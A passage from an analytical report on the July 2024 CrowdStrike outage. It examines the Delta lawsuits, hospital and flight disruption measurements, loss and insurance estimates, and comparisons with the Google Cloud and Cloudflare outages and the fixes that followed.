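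CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, asked in a letter to Delta why other airlines had recovered so much faster, and accused Delta of misleadingly portraying CrowdStrike as responsible for the airline's own IT decisions. In a later statement quoted by Security Management magazine, CrowdStrike blamed Delta's "failure to modernize its antiquated IT infrastructure". Microsoft also blamed Delta's outdated systems.

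The companies also disagree about offers of help. CrowdStrike said that its chief executive, George Kurtz, had personally contacted Bastian and got no answer. Microsoft's lawyers wrote that Delta had repeatedly turned down technical assistance, according to *Microsoft's Dechert Attys Slam Delta On Outage Suit Threat* (Atkins, 2024). Bastian said CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. Delta complained in letters that CrowdStrike had shown no urgency and that its offers came too late, according to AirlineGeeks' *Delta, CrowdStrike Trade Lawsuits Over July Meltdown*.

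More technicians would surely have sped up server repairs, but they would probably have helped less with the crew backlog, because the tracking program was already running by late Friday morning. If Samant's timing is right, the argument over who refused whose help concerns only part of the delay.

Delta and CrowdStrike disagree less about why Delta recovered slowly than their letters suggest. Delta says its systems were unusually exposed to a Windows failure, and CrowdStrike says they were unusually old. Both could be true, and both explanations attribute the long recovery to Delta's own systems. The companies still dispute whether a supplier that crashes a customer's computers must also pay for the customer's slow recovery. Neither has published the evidence needed to distinguish the effect of exposure from that of age, such as a list of which systems crashed, when each came back and how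 old it was.

### Consent, contract and the lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. The complaint (Delta Air Lines, 2024) included claims for computer trespass, breach of contract, fraud, a defective product and gross negligence, and Delta asked for punitive damages. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*, Delta accused CrowdStrike of cutting corners for profit on the testing and certification it advertised.

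On 16 May 2025, Judge Ellerbe let Delta go ahead with its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and with a narrower fraud claim, which alleges that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's computers. She dismissed the part of the fraud claim about statements made before the companies signed their contract on 30 June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn the product liability claim and another under Georgia's Fair Business Practices Act, CRN reports.

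Delta had paid CrowdStrike to install software on its computers, but it argues that the July file was a trespass because it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. Both companies could be sincere, because customers could hold back new program code but not content updates like the July file. Delta may have held back the code believing that this stopped all automatic updates. If so, CrowdStrike had more power over Delta's computers than Delta's managers thought they had granted.

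The contract could matter more than any of the claims, because it caps each company's liability at twice the price of the subscription and excludes indirect losses such as lost revenue. These limits do not apply to gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Carlinsky put CrowdStrike's maximum liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, while Delta wants at least $500 million. A finding of gross negligence, rather than ordinary carelessness, could therefore raise the sum at stake more than fiftyfold. Delta's general arguments for damages beyond the contract did not persuade Ellerbe.

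CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court the same day Delta sued, asking for a ruling that the contract limits what it owes. Delta asked the federal court to dismiss the case, calling it a "transparent attempt" to avoid the state suit, according to Law360's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. Delta Air Lines, Inc* (2024). AJC reported that both suits were still pending in June 2026.

In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that Delta's case was in discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. It said it could not estimate how much it might lose. CrowdStrike spent $18 million that quarter, net of insurance, on the outage and related matters, which is more than the most it says it could owe Delta.

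Passengers' lawsuits have had mixed results. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their suit against CrowdStrike in June 2025, ruling that federal airline deregulation law bars such claims under state law, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. In May 2025, a federal judge in Atlanta ruled that Delta must face a proposed class action by passengers who say it refused them full refunds.

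### The federal inquiry

The US Department of Transportation opened an investigation of Delta on 23 July 2024, while the airline was still cancelling flights. Pete Buttigieg, then the transportation secretary, was concerned about long waits for help and unaccompanied children stuck at airports. Passengers had sent the department more than 5,000 complaints. The department also set out to learn why Delta was recovering more slowly than other airlines, the Associated Press reported.

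On 15 June 2026 the department announced that it had closed the investigation without seeking a penalty, a decision it had made in November 2025. A spokesperson said Delta's passengers had received prompt refunds, adequate help with baggage and appropriate disability assistance. The department still directed Delta to provide adequate customer service, including telling passengers in good time that they can ask for a refund.

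Delta welcomed the closure as recognition of how it had cared for its customers. But the department also gave a reason unrelated to Delta's conduct, a presidential instruction that enforcement should serve the public interest. It was also closing or softening other airline cases. Shepardson notes that in December it waived an $11 million fine that was part of Southwest's settlement over the 2022 collapse. The closure is therefore weak evidence that Delta treated its passengers well. It is not evidence about why Delta recovered so slowly, because the department did not explain that in its statement. Of the people looking into the slow recovery, only the federal investigators had no financial stake in the answer.

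### Same permissions, different damage

Falcon had the same permissions at ECU Health as at the airlines, so they cannot explain why the damage differed. The work that depended on the crashed machines explains it better. A nurse whose workstation had crashed could walk to another one or use a phone, and one crashed workstation did not make work harder on the next ward. Delta's crew planners needed up-to-date information about the whole airline at once, and every hour of stopped flights gave them more to sort out. This fits the idea that integration depth depends on what an organisation does with its computers as well as on what the software is allowed to do to them.

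These cases also give some support to the rival explanation, that the damage depended on how easily systems could be recovered. Delta's first day was bad, but most of its cancellations came after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file and the crew-tracking program was back online. If Delta had recovered as quickly as United, it would have had a costly weekend instead of a federal investigation. ECU Health's servers also crashed, but this did little harm because a restart returned them to a clean state.

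ECU Health's staff were judging their own work, and the companies in court want to win or avoid paying, so their accounts are most reliable where opponents agree or where someone admits a failing. Delta and CrowdStrike agree about the cause of the crashes and Delta's slow recovery, and ECU Health's staff admitted that they called their executive late. Homesite's statement that United was back online by Monday supports CrowdStrike's comparison between the airlines, and Homesite has no stake in CrowdStrike's quarrel with Delta.

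Such accounts are much weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can test how Delta would have done with a newer crew-tracking program, or what would have happened if the faulty file had reached North Carolina at noon. They are also weak evidence of how typical a case is. ECU Health published an account of a recovery that went well. A hospital that lost its patient records for two days would have had less reason to publish one, and its lawyers might have advised against it.

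## Measurements and loss estimates: how large the harm was

Researchers who monitored US hospitals over the internet detected disruption at about a third of them on 19 July, and airlines cancelled nearly one in twenty of the world's scheduled flights that day. These measurements cover far more organisations than the case reports do, and they don't depend on organisations being willing to describe their own failures. Estimates of financial loss are weaker evidence, because most come from models built by firms in the insurance business. No published study appears to have measured harm to patients.

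### Scanning hospitals from outside

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses data from scans of hospitals' internet connections. The team, at the University of California, San Diego, had built the scanning system to detect ransomware, malicious software that locks computers until the victim pays. The system was already running, so they had data from the two weeks before the outage, and they kept scanning for two weeks after it. The study covers US hospitals that keep patient records in software from Epic, a large supplier.

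Every three hours, the team's program contacted each hospital's internet addresses and counted how many responded. The team recorded downtime when the count differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much a number normally varies). If 100 addresses usually responded, with a standard deviation of 3, a count of 94 would count as downtime. Every two and a half hours, a second program contacted the connections that outside apps use to request data from the record system. The team counted a connection as down if it didn't respond.

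Tully and colleagues found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0%. They detected 460 of these only through address scans, 206 only through record connections, and 93 through both. Record connection failures rose from a mean of 6.0 a day before the outage to 128 on 19 July, then fell to 10.5 a day. The organisations whose connections failed run 299 hospitals.

The record connections are the stronger evidence, because the paper compares them with ordinary days. It reports no such comparison for the address scans, and two standard deviations is a fairly loose threshold. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2% of scans would fall that far below average by chance. With eight independent scans a day, roughly one hospital in six would show downtime on an ordinary day. Successive scans surely resemble each other, so the real number is probably much lower, but some of the 460 may be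 false alarms. Excluding all 460 leaves 299 hospitals, or 13%.

Four researchers then worked out by hand what the 1,098 disrupted services were for, mostly by visiting their web addresses and reading the code of the pages. They classified 239 (21.8%) as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 as relevant to research. The remaining 57.5% were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. The patient-facing services include fetal monitoring and access to X-ray images, but also websites where patients book appointments, so the figure of 239 doesn't measure how many disruptions endangered patients.

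### How quickly hospitals recovered

According to the paper, 321 services (58.1%) recovered within six hours and 43 (7.8%) were down for more than 48 hours. The word "services" is almost certainly a mistake for "hospitals". The percentages fit a total of 553, which is the number of hospitals that the address scans picked up (460 plus 93), whereas 321 is only 29% of the 1,098 services.

Press reports have repeated the confusion. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports that 43 services had outages of more than 48 hours. Digital Health Insights' *Over 750 hospitals suffered disruptions from 2024 CrowdStrike event* (2025) gives the share of hospitals with outages that long as 3.9%, which is 43 divided by 1,098. The better figure is 7.8% of the hospitals that the address scans detected.

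Connections to records were down for a median of 5.1 hours. Such fast recoveries are hard to reconcile with the statement in the paper's introduction that every affected computer needed direct manual repair. They are more consistent with what happened at ECU Health, where a restart fixed most machines. However, hospitals probably repaired their servers first, so the outage may have lasted longer for staff on the wards.

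### CrowdStrike's objection

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" in a statement printed in the Becker's Hospital Review article *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. It complained that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or Falcon, had not confirmed their findings with the hospitals, and had ignored a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

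The scans cannot identify the cause of a failure, so the link to CrowdStrike rests on timing. A twentyfold rise in failed connections on the day of the CrowdStrike outage would be strong circumstantial evidence if nothing else had gone wrong, but Azure's Central US region also had an outage that began on 18 July.

The Azure outage may explain the disruption at some of the 759 hospitals, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, follows the status reports of about 6,000 technology companies. According to its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), around 300 of them report an interruption on a normal workday, compared with 419 on 18 July and 700 on 19 July. This suggests that the Azure outage added about 120 companies on its first day, while the day of the CrowdStrike outage was about 400 above normal.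 Tully and colleagues also note that their scans measure cloud services poorly, so the scans would have missed much of a cloud failure.

The complaint about confirmation is fair, and the researchers largely concede it. Without hearing from a hospital's clinicians, they could not rule out that staff had kept a system usable despite the failed connection. At ECU Health, for example, the record system kept running even though about a third of the servers leading to it were hit.

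The scans can also miss serious disruption because they cover public connections, not the workstations on the wards. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 45,000 computers crashed at Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, and staff had to document care on paper. A hospital could have lost all its workstations and still counted as undisrupted if its public servers kept responding. The true number of disrupted hospitals could therefore be higher or lower than 759. CrowdStrike could settle much of this, since it knows which hospitals run Falcon and when their sensors went offline, but its statement didn't include those figures.

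### Harm to patients

The outage disrupted medical care. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption Across Industries Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others were delaying or cancelling procedures or diverting patients. Some local emergency call centres were also down. In the UK, the outage took down EMIS, a computer system that more than half of general practices use, according to Computer Weekly's *Fortune 500 stands to lose $5bn plus from CrowdStrike incident* (2024).

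None of these sources gives the number of delayed treatments, unanswered emergency calls or missed consultations. The number of emergency calls would be hard to interpret anyway. The London Ambulance Service received 4,500 that day, according to a newspaper headline cited by Tully and colleagues, but the headline also mentions heat of 31°C, which makes people ill too.

Tully and colleagues did not study patient outcomes, and they write that such data are generally lacking for hospital computer failures. Hospital records could supply some of this data. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* used records from English hospitals to measure the effects of the 2017 ransomware attack. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by 6%, and those hospitals cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments. A similar analysis of the July 2024 outage seems feasible, at least in England.

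Until someone makes that comparison, the effect on patients will remain unknown. Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, and most of the outages in the scans lasted only hours. But staff may not have practised those procedures. Paul Biddinger, Mass General Brigham's chief preparedness officer, guessed that perhaps half of its workforce had never really worked on paper. If the outage harmed a few patients at each of several hundred hospitals, individual hospitals might not have noticed a pattern.

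### Five thousand flights

Cirium, an aviation data company, counted 5,078 cancelled flights worldwide on 19 July, or 4.6% of the day's schedule. DW's *CrowdStrike outage* put that schedule at over 110,000 flights. FlightAware, a flight-tracking website, counted 5,171 cancellations, including 3,403 in the United States, according to TravMagazine. Lower figures, such as the 4,400 in ABC News' *Your flight was canceled by the technology outage*, date from earlier in the day.

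Both counts include flights that airlines would have cancelled anyway, for instance because of storms. Airport Technology reported that Cirium counted 53,407 cancellations in June, or about 1,800 a day. If airlines would otherwise have cancelled about that many flights on 19 July, the outage caused roughly 3,300 of that day's cancellations.

A count for one day also leaves out later cancellations. Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, more than all the world's airlines cancelled on the Friday. That day Delta cancelled a little over a quarter of its flights, while Spirit, a US budget airline, cancelled nearly a third, according to OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024). By Sunday Spirit was below 10% and Delta was still at around 25%. EasyJet's cancellations in Europe rose over the weekend, to more than 12% on Sunday, because crews had reached their legal limit on working hours and aircraft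 were short. The size of the first day's disruption was evidently a poor guide to how long an airline would take to recover.

### Countries with little CrowdStrike software

China's large airlines ran almost normally, which OAG attributes to their not using CrowdStrike software. Chinese banks also kept working, although some foreign companies' branches and luxury hotels in the country had trouble. Russia and Iran, where sanctions restrict the use of American technology, reported no disruption.

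Cirium's data show the most disruption in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and very little in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Aviation News Online's *Cirium's July OTP report shows impact of CrowdStrike disruption* attributes this to the affected regions' heavy dependence on Microsoft systems, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Windows is also common in China. The most likely reason Latin America had so little disruption is that fewer of its airlines and airports had bought Falcon. The time of day doesn't explain it, since the file arrived there at about the same time of night as in North America.

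These differences between countries show that some reach was necessary for the harm, because Falcon's kernel access did no direct damage where nobody ran the software. But a country without Falcon had neither its reach nor its kernel access, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more elsewhere.

### How Parametrix reached $5.4 billion

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix announced it on 24 July 2024, five days after the outage. It based the estimate on its monitoring of technology companies, its records of past cloud outages and a model of the direct losses from interruptions, meaning lost revenue and extra expenses. Parametrix judged that the outage had disrupted about 125 of the companies and estimated the loss industry by industry. Its report gives no formula for turning hours of disruption into dollars,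 so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

The total equals 0.03% of the companies' combined annual revenue of $17.94 trillion, or about two and a half hours' worth. Parametrix gives the average loss as $44 million per Fortune 500 company, but that figure covers only the disrupted companies. Averaged over all 500, the loss would be about $11 million each.

Losses varied widely by industry. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that healthcare companies lost $1.938 billion, banks $1.149 billion and the six Fortune 500 airlines about $860 million, while the 130 manufacturers lost $36 million between them. Healthcare and banking together took 57% of the loss but earn only 20% of the revenue. The largest health companies in the Fortune 500 are insurers, pharmacy chains and drug wholesalers, so the healthcare figure does not mainly reflect losses at hospitals.

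Relative to revenue, the airlines lost over 400 times as much as the manufacturers. Parametrix's figures suggest that the airlines' higher rate of disruption and their larger losses when disrupted contributed about equally to this gap. Parametrix counted all six airlines as disrupted, but its average loss of $6 million per disrupted manufacturer implies that only about six manufacturers were. An airline was therefore about 22 times as likely to be disrupted. A disrupted airline lost about $143 million, roughly 20 times as much as a disrupted manufacturer of the same size.

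Parametrix's figures come from a model rather than measurements, and the company may have assumed from the start that an hour without computers costs an airline far more than a factory. The assumption is reasonable, but figures based on it can't be good evidence that an organisation's dependence on its computers matters as much as its exposure to the fault.

The estimate also leaves out many losses. Cappelletti (2024), in *CrowdStrike Disruption*, an article for the Society of Actuaries, points out that smaller US companies and foreign companies had direct losses too, and that others lost money because a supplier or customer was down. Neowin reports that Parametrix's chief executive, Jonatan Hatzor, told Reuters that worldwide losses could total $15 billion. Kovrr, another risk-modelling company, put the cost to the UK economy at £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion. These sums don't quite measure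 the cost to society, because they ignore the time that stranded passengers lost and can count a ticket refund as a loss even if the passenger then paid a competitor for the same trip.

### The airline figure against the airlines' own

Airlines are the only sector where outsiders can partly check Parametrix's model. Delta's $500 million loss and United's $114 million loss add up to $614 million. If Parametrix's airline estimate of $860 million is right, the other four airlines lost about $246 million combined.

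That seems too much, because at Delta's and United's rate of about $71,000 per cancelled flight, the other four would have had to cancel about 3,500 flights. American, by far the most likely of the four to have large losses, cancelled a little over 450 on the Friday, according to ABC News, and was nearly back to normal over the weekend. Parametrix's total for the airlines is therefore probably too high, perhaps by $100 million to $200 million, though it is the right order of magnitude.

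The average of $143 million per airline is more misleading, because it is close to United's loss but less than a third of Delta's. If Delta had recovered as fast as United and lost a similar amount, the sector's total would have been nearer $300 million, far below the model's estimate. Delta's slow recovery brought the actual total closer to the estimate, and a model based mainly on cloud outages probably could not have predicted that.

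### Why insurers paid so little

Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It based that percentage on studies of earlier events rather than claims from this one. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, includes an estimate by the modelling firm Guidewire Cyence. Carrier Management (2024) reported a minimum estimate from Property Claim Services (PCS), which tracks catastrophe losses. The risk analytics company CyberCube published a range for standalone cyber insurance policies, and Cappelletti cites an estimate by the rating agency Fitch.

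| Source of estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| PCS | At least $250 million |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Parametrix, Fortune 500 only | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Hatzor of Parametrix, worldwide | $1.5 billion to $3 billion |
| Fitch, worldwide | About $5 billion to $9 billion |

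The lower estimates look more plausible. A year later, people in the cyber insurance industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). CyberCube had thought the outage might be the largest single loss in the history of cyber insurance, but it also thought insurers should expect a loss of that size every two to six years.

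The small insurance payments understate the harm. Cyber policies typically pay nothing for the first 4 to 12 hours of an interruption, and many companies were working again by then. Some policies cover only malicious acts, and ordinary business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage. Large companies also tend to bear the first part of any loss themselves, as United did with its first $50 million.

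Few insured companies had anything to claim for. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance worldwide, Fortune (2024) reported. Like Microsoft's figure of less than 1% of Windows machines, this estimate can mislead because the outage hit some groups much harder than others. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the security software market in 2023, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but its customers were concentrated in the Fortune 500. Parametrix counted a quarter of the Fortune 500 as disrupted, including every airline on the list, and the hospital scans showed disruption at a third of the hospitals they covered.

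The objection that "less than one percent" uses the wrong denominator is therefore largely right, because CrowdStrike was widely used among the organisations whose failures the public notices. Yet if Parametrix's count is roughly correct, fewer than half of CrowdStrike's 298 Fortune 500 customers had a disruption large enough to be counted, so using the software did not by itself determine how much harm a company suffered.

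## Comparable outages and later repairs: which feature did the damage

The CrowdStrike outage combined kernel access, simultaneous release and slow recovery, so it alone cannot show how much each contributed to the damage. Three other failures combined these features differently. In April 2024, a fault involving CrowdStrike's Linux sensor stopped whole machines, but apparently not many. On 12 June 2025, Google copied a bad policy entry to its data centres worldwide within seconds. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, did much the same with an oversized file. Both companies restored most of their services in about three hours.

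Some later papers give wrong dates. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, puts the CrowdStrike outage in June 2024 and the Cloudflare outage in October 2025, and treats all of CrowdStrike's customers as victims. The companies' own reports are more reliable for dates and times because engineers wrote them within days, from their own records, but they are less reliable on how much harm customers suffered.

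### Linux servers in April 2024

Falcon also runs on Linux, an operating system common on servers. In April 2024, users of Debian, a free version of Linux, reported that machines with a new release of the Debian kernel were crashing. Damian (2024) described the problem in *Bug#1069642* on 22 April. The next day, another user confirmed an earlier suspicion about Falcon, reporting that it was on all of their affected servers and laptops and that their home computer had no such trouble. The maintainer, Blank (2024), closed the report and asked users not to submit further reports from machines running Falcon.

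According to Neowin, all of a civic technology lab's Debian servers crashed at the same time and would not start again until staff removed Falcon. It's FOSS adds that CrowdStrike took a day to respond and then asked for more proof. Weeks later, CrowdStrike told the lab that its own tests had not covered this Debian configuration, which it supposedly supported. These details come from one user's forum post, and CrowdStrike does not appear to have published its own report. TechSpot left out the lab and wrote that the update had crashed all Debian servers, which can't be right because the update could not affect servers without Falcon.

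It isn't clear whose update triggered the crashes. Neowin blames CrowdStrike's, but the Debian users were writing about a new Debian kernel. In an online discussion with the Linux developer Matthew Garrett, one participant said the problem was the combination of that kernel with any sensor version from 7.10 to 7.14. If that is correct, the trigger was probably Debian's update, which reached each organisation when its own staff installed it. In that case, CrowdStrike would have had to test the sensor with the new kernel to prevent the crashes, because staging its own releases would not have helped.

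Falcon had about as much power over these machines as over Windows computers in July, and an organisation that ran all its servers this way could lose all of them. But a machine crashed only if it had Debian, the new kernel and Falcon, and Garrett believed it also had to be using Falcon's older kernel driver. Few people outside the affected organisations noticed until the Windows outage made reporters look for earlier cases. Falcon's deep access was enough to stop one lab's work, but the crashes affected too few machines to cause a public emergency.

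### Google Cloud: blank fields in a policy

Google Cloud rents out computers and software. When a customer's program sends a request to one of its services, a system called Service Control first checks whether the customer has permission and has stayed within its quota. Each region has its own Service Control and its own database of policies. Google manages quotas globally, so it copies a change in one region's database to the other regions almost instantly.

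Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a maker of booking software, reprints Google's full incident report. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time and saw no problem, because the new code would run only when a policy triggered it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, Google's system added a policy with blank fields, and every region had a copy within seconds. The new code tried to read the missing data and had no way to handle the error, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

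This was nearly the same sequence as at CrowdStrike. Both companies released faulty code in stages, but nothing triggered the fault at that point. Both later triggered it with data they sent everywhere at once. The fault went unnoticed for two weeks at Google and almost five months at CrowdStrike.

Google recovered far faster. Its engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, and they had applied it worldwide within 40 minutes. Small regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the policy database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes. Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting a random, increasing time before each retry, but Service Control did not.

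The incident lasted three hours and affected more than 70 cloud products and ten office products, including Gmail (Google, 2025). Rented computers that were already running kept working, because Service Control could reject new requests but could not shut down a customer's server. Ventrata had trouble with online orders and payments, and reported a full recovery about four hours after the outage began. That could cost a business an evening's sales, but nobody at Ventrata had to repair a computer by hand.

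The outage also took down the system Google uses to inform customers, so Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Like Delta's Windows backups, these safeguards depended on the same systems whose failure they were meant to guard against.

### Cloudflare: a list that grew too long

When someone opens a website that uses Cloudflare, the request goes through Cloudflare's network first. A program called the core proxy applies the site's security settings and then fetches the page. Part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program. Website owners can set rules that block requests with suspicious scores. The traits, or features, that the model uses are listed in a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes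 and sends it to its whole network to respond quickly to new bots.

Cloudflare (2025) explains that it changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. One of its queries relied on only one set of tables being visible. The change made a second set visible, so the query put many duplicate entries into the feature file. The proxy had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.

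The newer version of Cloudflare's proxy checked the length of the list and correctly detected that the file was too long, but it had no code to handle that result, so the program stopped. CrowdStrike had no bounds check where it needed one. Cloudflare's case suggests that a check alone would not have been enough, because the software also needs a safe fallback when the check fails, such as keeping the previous file.

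Errors began at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. Finding the cause took much longer. Cloudflare was changing its database in stages, so the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Every five minutes the network could receive either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and for a while the engineers suspected an attack.

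Cloudflare stopped the bad files at 14:24 and had a good one in place worldwide by 14:30. Everything was back to normal at 17:06. InfoQ (2026) puts the main disruption at about two hours and ten minutes, but Cloudflare's timeline fits three hours better. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic. Many people also could not log in to workplace applications through Cloudflare's Access service, though anyone already logged in could keep using them.

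The same bad file affected customers differently, which makes this outage especially useful for testing the claim about depth. Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one. Visitors to sites on the new proxy got error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as a bot. Customers with rules for blocking bots turned away many real visitors, while customers whose rules didn't use the score noticed nothing.

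The last two groups received the same wrong output from the same model at the same time. Only the group that had let the score trigger an automatic action was harmed. Cloudflare did not assign customers to these groups at random, but the cause of the difference is clear enough that this hardly matters.

### What differed between the outages

| Outage | Defect | Spread | What the fault could stop | Recovery | Consequences |
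|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike on Windows, 19 July 2024 | A rule used an input that the sensor did not supply | Customers' online machines over 78 minutes | The whole computer | About 99% of sensors online after ten days | About 8.5 million crashed machines; airlines, hospitals and banks disrupted worldwide |
| CrowdStrike on Linux, April 2024 | The sensor did not work with a new Debian kernel | Probably whenever each organisation updated | The whole computer | Staff had to remove Falcon; total time unknown | One lab lost all its Debian servers; a few other users reported crashes |
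| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Blank fields in a policy crashed the checking system | Worldwide within seconds | New requests to Google's services | Most regions within two hours, all within about three | Errors in more than 80 products |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A feature list was longer than the proxy allowed | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes | Web traffic through the newer proxy | Most traffic after three hours, everything after less than six | Error pages and failed logins across many websites |

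The CrowdStrike outage on Windows lasted much longer than the others, and the clearest difference between them is in recovery. Google and Cloudflare ran the failed software on their own servers, which stayed connected, so a few engineers could repair everything from one place. CrowdStrike's software crashed computers that belonged to other people, and many of those computers could not stay on long enough to download the repair. Speed of release can't explain the longer outage, since Google's bad data spread faster than CrowdStrike's.

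The features seem to multiply each other's effects. A rough measure of the disruption is the number of machines that fail, times the share of work that stops on each, times the hours until they recover. If the average Windows machine was down for 24 hours, cutting that to three would have saved as much machine time as sparing seven out of every eight machines. If any of the three numbers is close to zero, the total is small, as it was in the Linux crashes. So no single feature did the damage in July 2024, although recoverability probably explains most of the difference from the Google and Cloudflare outages.

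This measure is crude, because an hour without check-in desks is worse than an hour without a donation page, and because delays can build on each other, as they did at Delta. Google and Cloudflare did not publish estimates of their customers' losses, so nobody can compare the costs. All four systems were deeply integrated, meaning that other work stopped when they did, so the comparison can't show how much harm a shallowly integrated system with enormous reach might cause. The closest example is the Cloudflare customers who ignored the bot score, and they had no trouble.

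An essay published by USENIX, a computing association, suggests a different kind of cause, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that most serious accidents result from some mixture of mismanagement, too few resources and pressure to produce. The argument has some merit, because all three companies missed ordinary precautions. CrowdStrike could have tried the new rule on one machine, Google could have tried its new check on internal projects first, and Cloudflare could have made its software handle an overlong file. But such failings better explain why a defect got through than why one defect disrupted some customers for an evening and another disrupted Delta for five days.

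### Staged release for data as well as code

A staged release reduces the first of the three numbers, the number of machines that receive a defect. In its plan after the outages, Cloudflare requires the team responsible for each service to decide in advance which measurements would indicate success or failure, how the release should widen, and what to do if it fails.

A staged release with automatic rollback can stop a fault before anyone understands it. Cloudflare detected the November errors in three minutes but needed almost three hours to find and remove the cause. If only a small part of the network had received the new file, an automatic rollback could have ended the incident while engineers were still looking for the cause. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have been even easier to catch, because it crashed ordinary machines so quickly. If the company had sent it to 1% of machines and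 waited half an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

All three companies were already releasing program code in stages before their outages, but they had treated data such as rules, policies and feature lists as less dangerous, though a program's behaviour depends on both. Cloudflare was also changing its database gradually, but each part of the database could produce a file for the entire network.

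CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare have since tried to close that gap. CrowdStrike has staged its content updates since August 2024. Google promised to copy policy data in steps, with time to detect problems, and to keep new features switched off by default. Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when another instant worldwide change disrupted about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes. It then made the repairs a company-wide priority under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small", and in May 2026 it reported that it had completed the work that would have avoided both outages. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring antivirus vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them.

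Releasing an update in stages helps only if the first group resembles the rest and the fault appears before the next stage. Google's region-by-region release of its new quota check met neither condition, because no region had a policy that used the check. A company can avoid this problem by testing with data that makes the new code run, as CrowdStrike now says it does.

### Repairing a computer that will not start

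Microsoft announced its response to the outage, the Windows Resiliency Initiative, in November 2024. Its quick machine recovery feature is meant to shorten repairs. In July 2024, Stanford UIT's *Crowdstrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* warned that some machines could crash before downloading the corrected file. At the University of Michigan's engineering college, IT staff had to be physically present in most cases, according to CAEN's *Resolved*.

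Quick machine recovery uses the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system that a computer can start when its normal copy of Windows repeatedly fails to load. Drivers like CrowdStrike's don't load there. The computer connects to the network, sends information about the crash to Microsoft and checks Windows Update for a fix. If Microsoft has prepared one, the computer installs it and restarts normally. If not, it can try again later.

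The repair for the July 2024 fault would have been simple, since it only had to delete one file. Microsoft would still have needed to write and test it, and to be careful about sending it to millions of machines at once. But once the repair was sent, a computer in a locked office could have recovered overnight without a technician.

The tool became generally available for Windows 11 in the summer of 2025. Microsoft switched it on by default for home computers and left the choice to administrators in large organisations. At launch it needed a wired connection or a Wi-Fi network with an ordinary shared password, which many hospitals and companies don't use. The organisations that suffered most in 2024 therefore had more to do than home users before they could benefit. Because the tool was made for Windows 11, it would also have done little for the 40,000 servers that Delta said its staff had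 to reset.

Quick repair can also cause problems. When Google's system restarted, it overloaded a database, and when Cloudflare restored its service, a backlog of login attempts slowed its control panel for most of another hour. Restoring millions of office computers at once could similarly strain the systems they connect to. Even so, most managers would prefer slow logins to computers that won't start.

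### Taking security software out of the kernel

A fault in security software stops less work if the software runs outside the kernel. *Learning from the Recent Windows/Falcon Sensor Outage* (2024), a page by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, argues that the real problem in July 2024 was the kernel driver that read the configuration file rather than the file itself.

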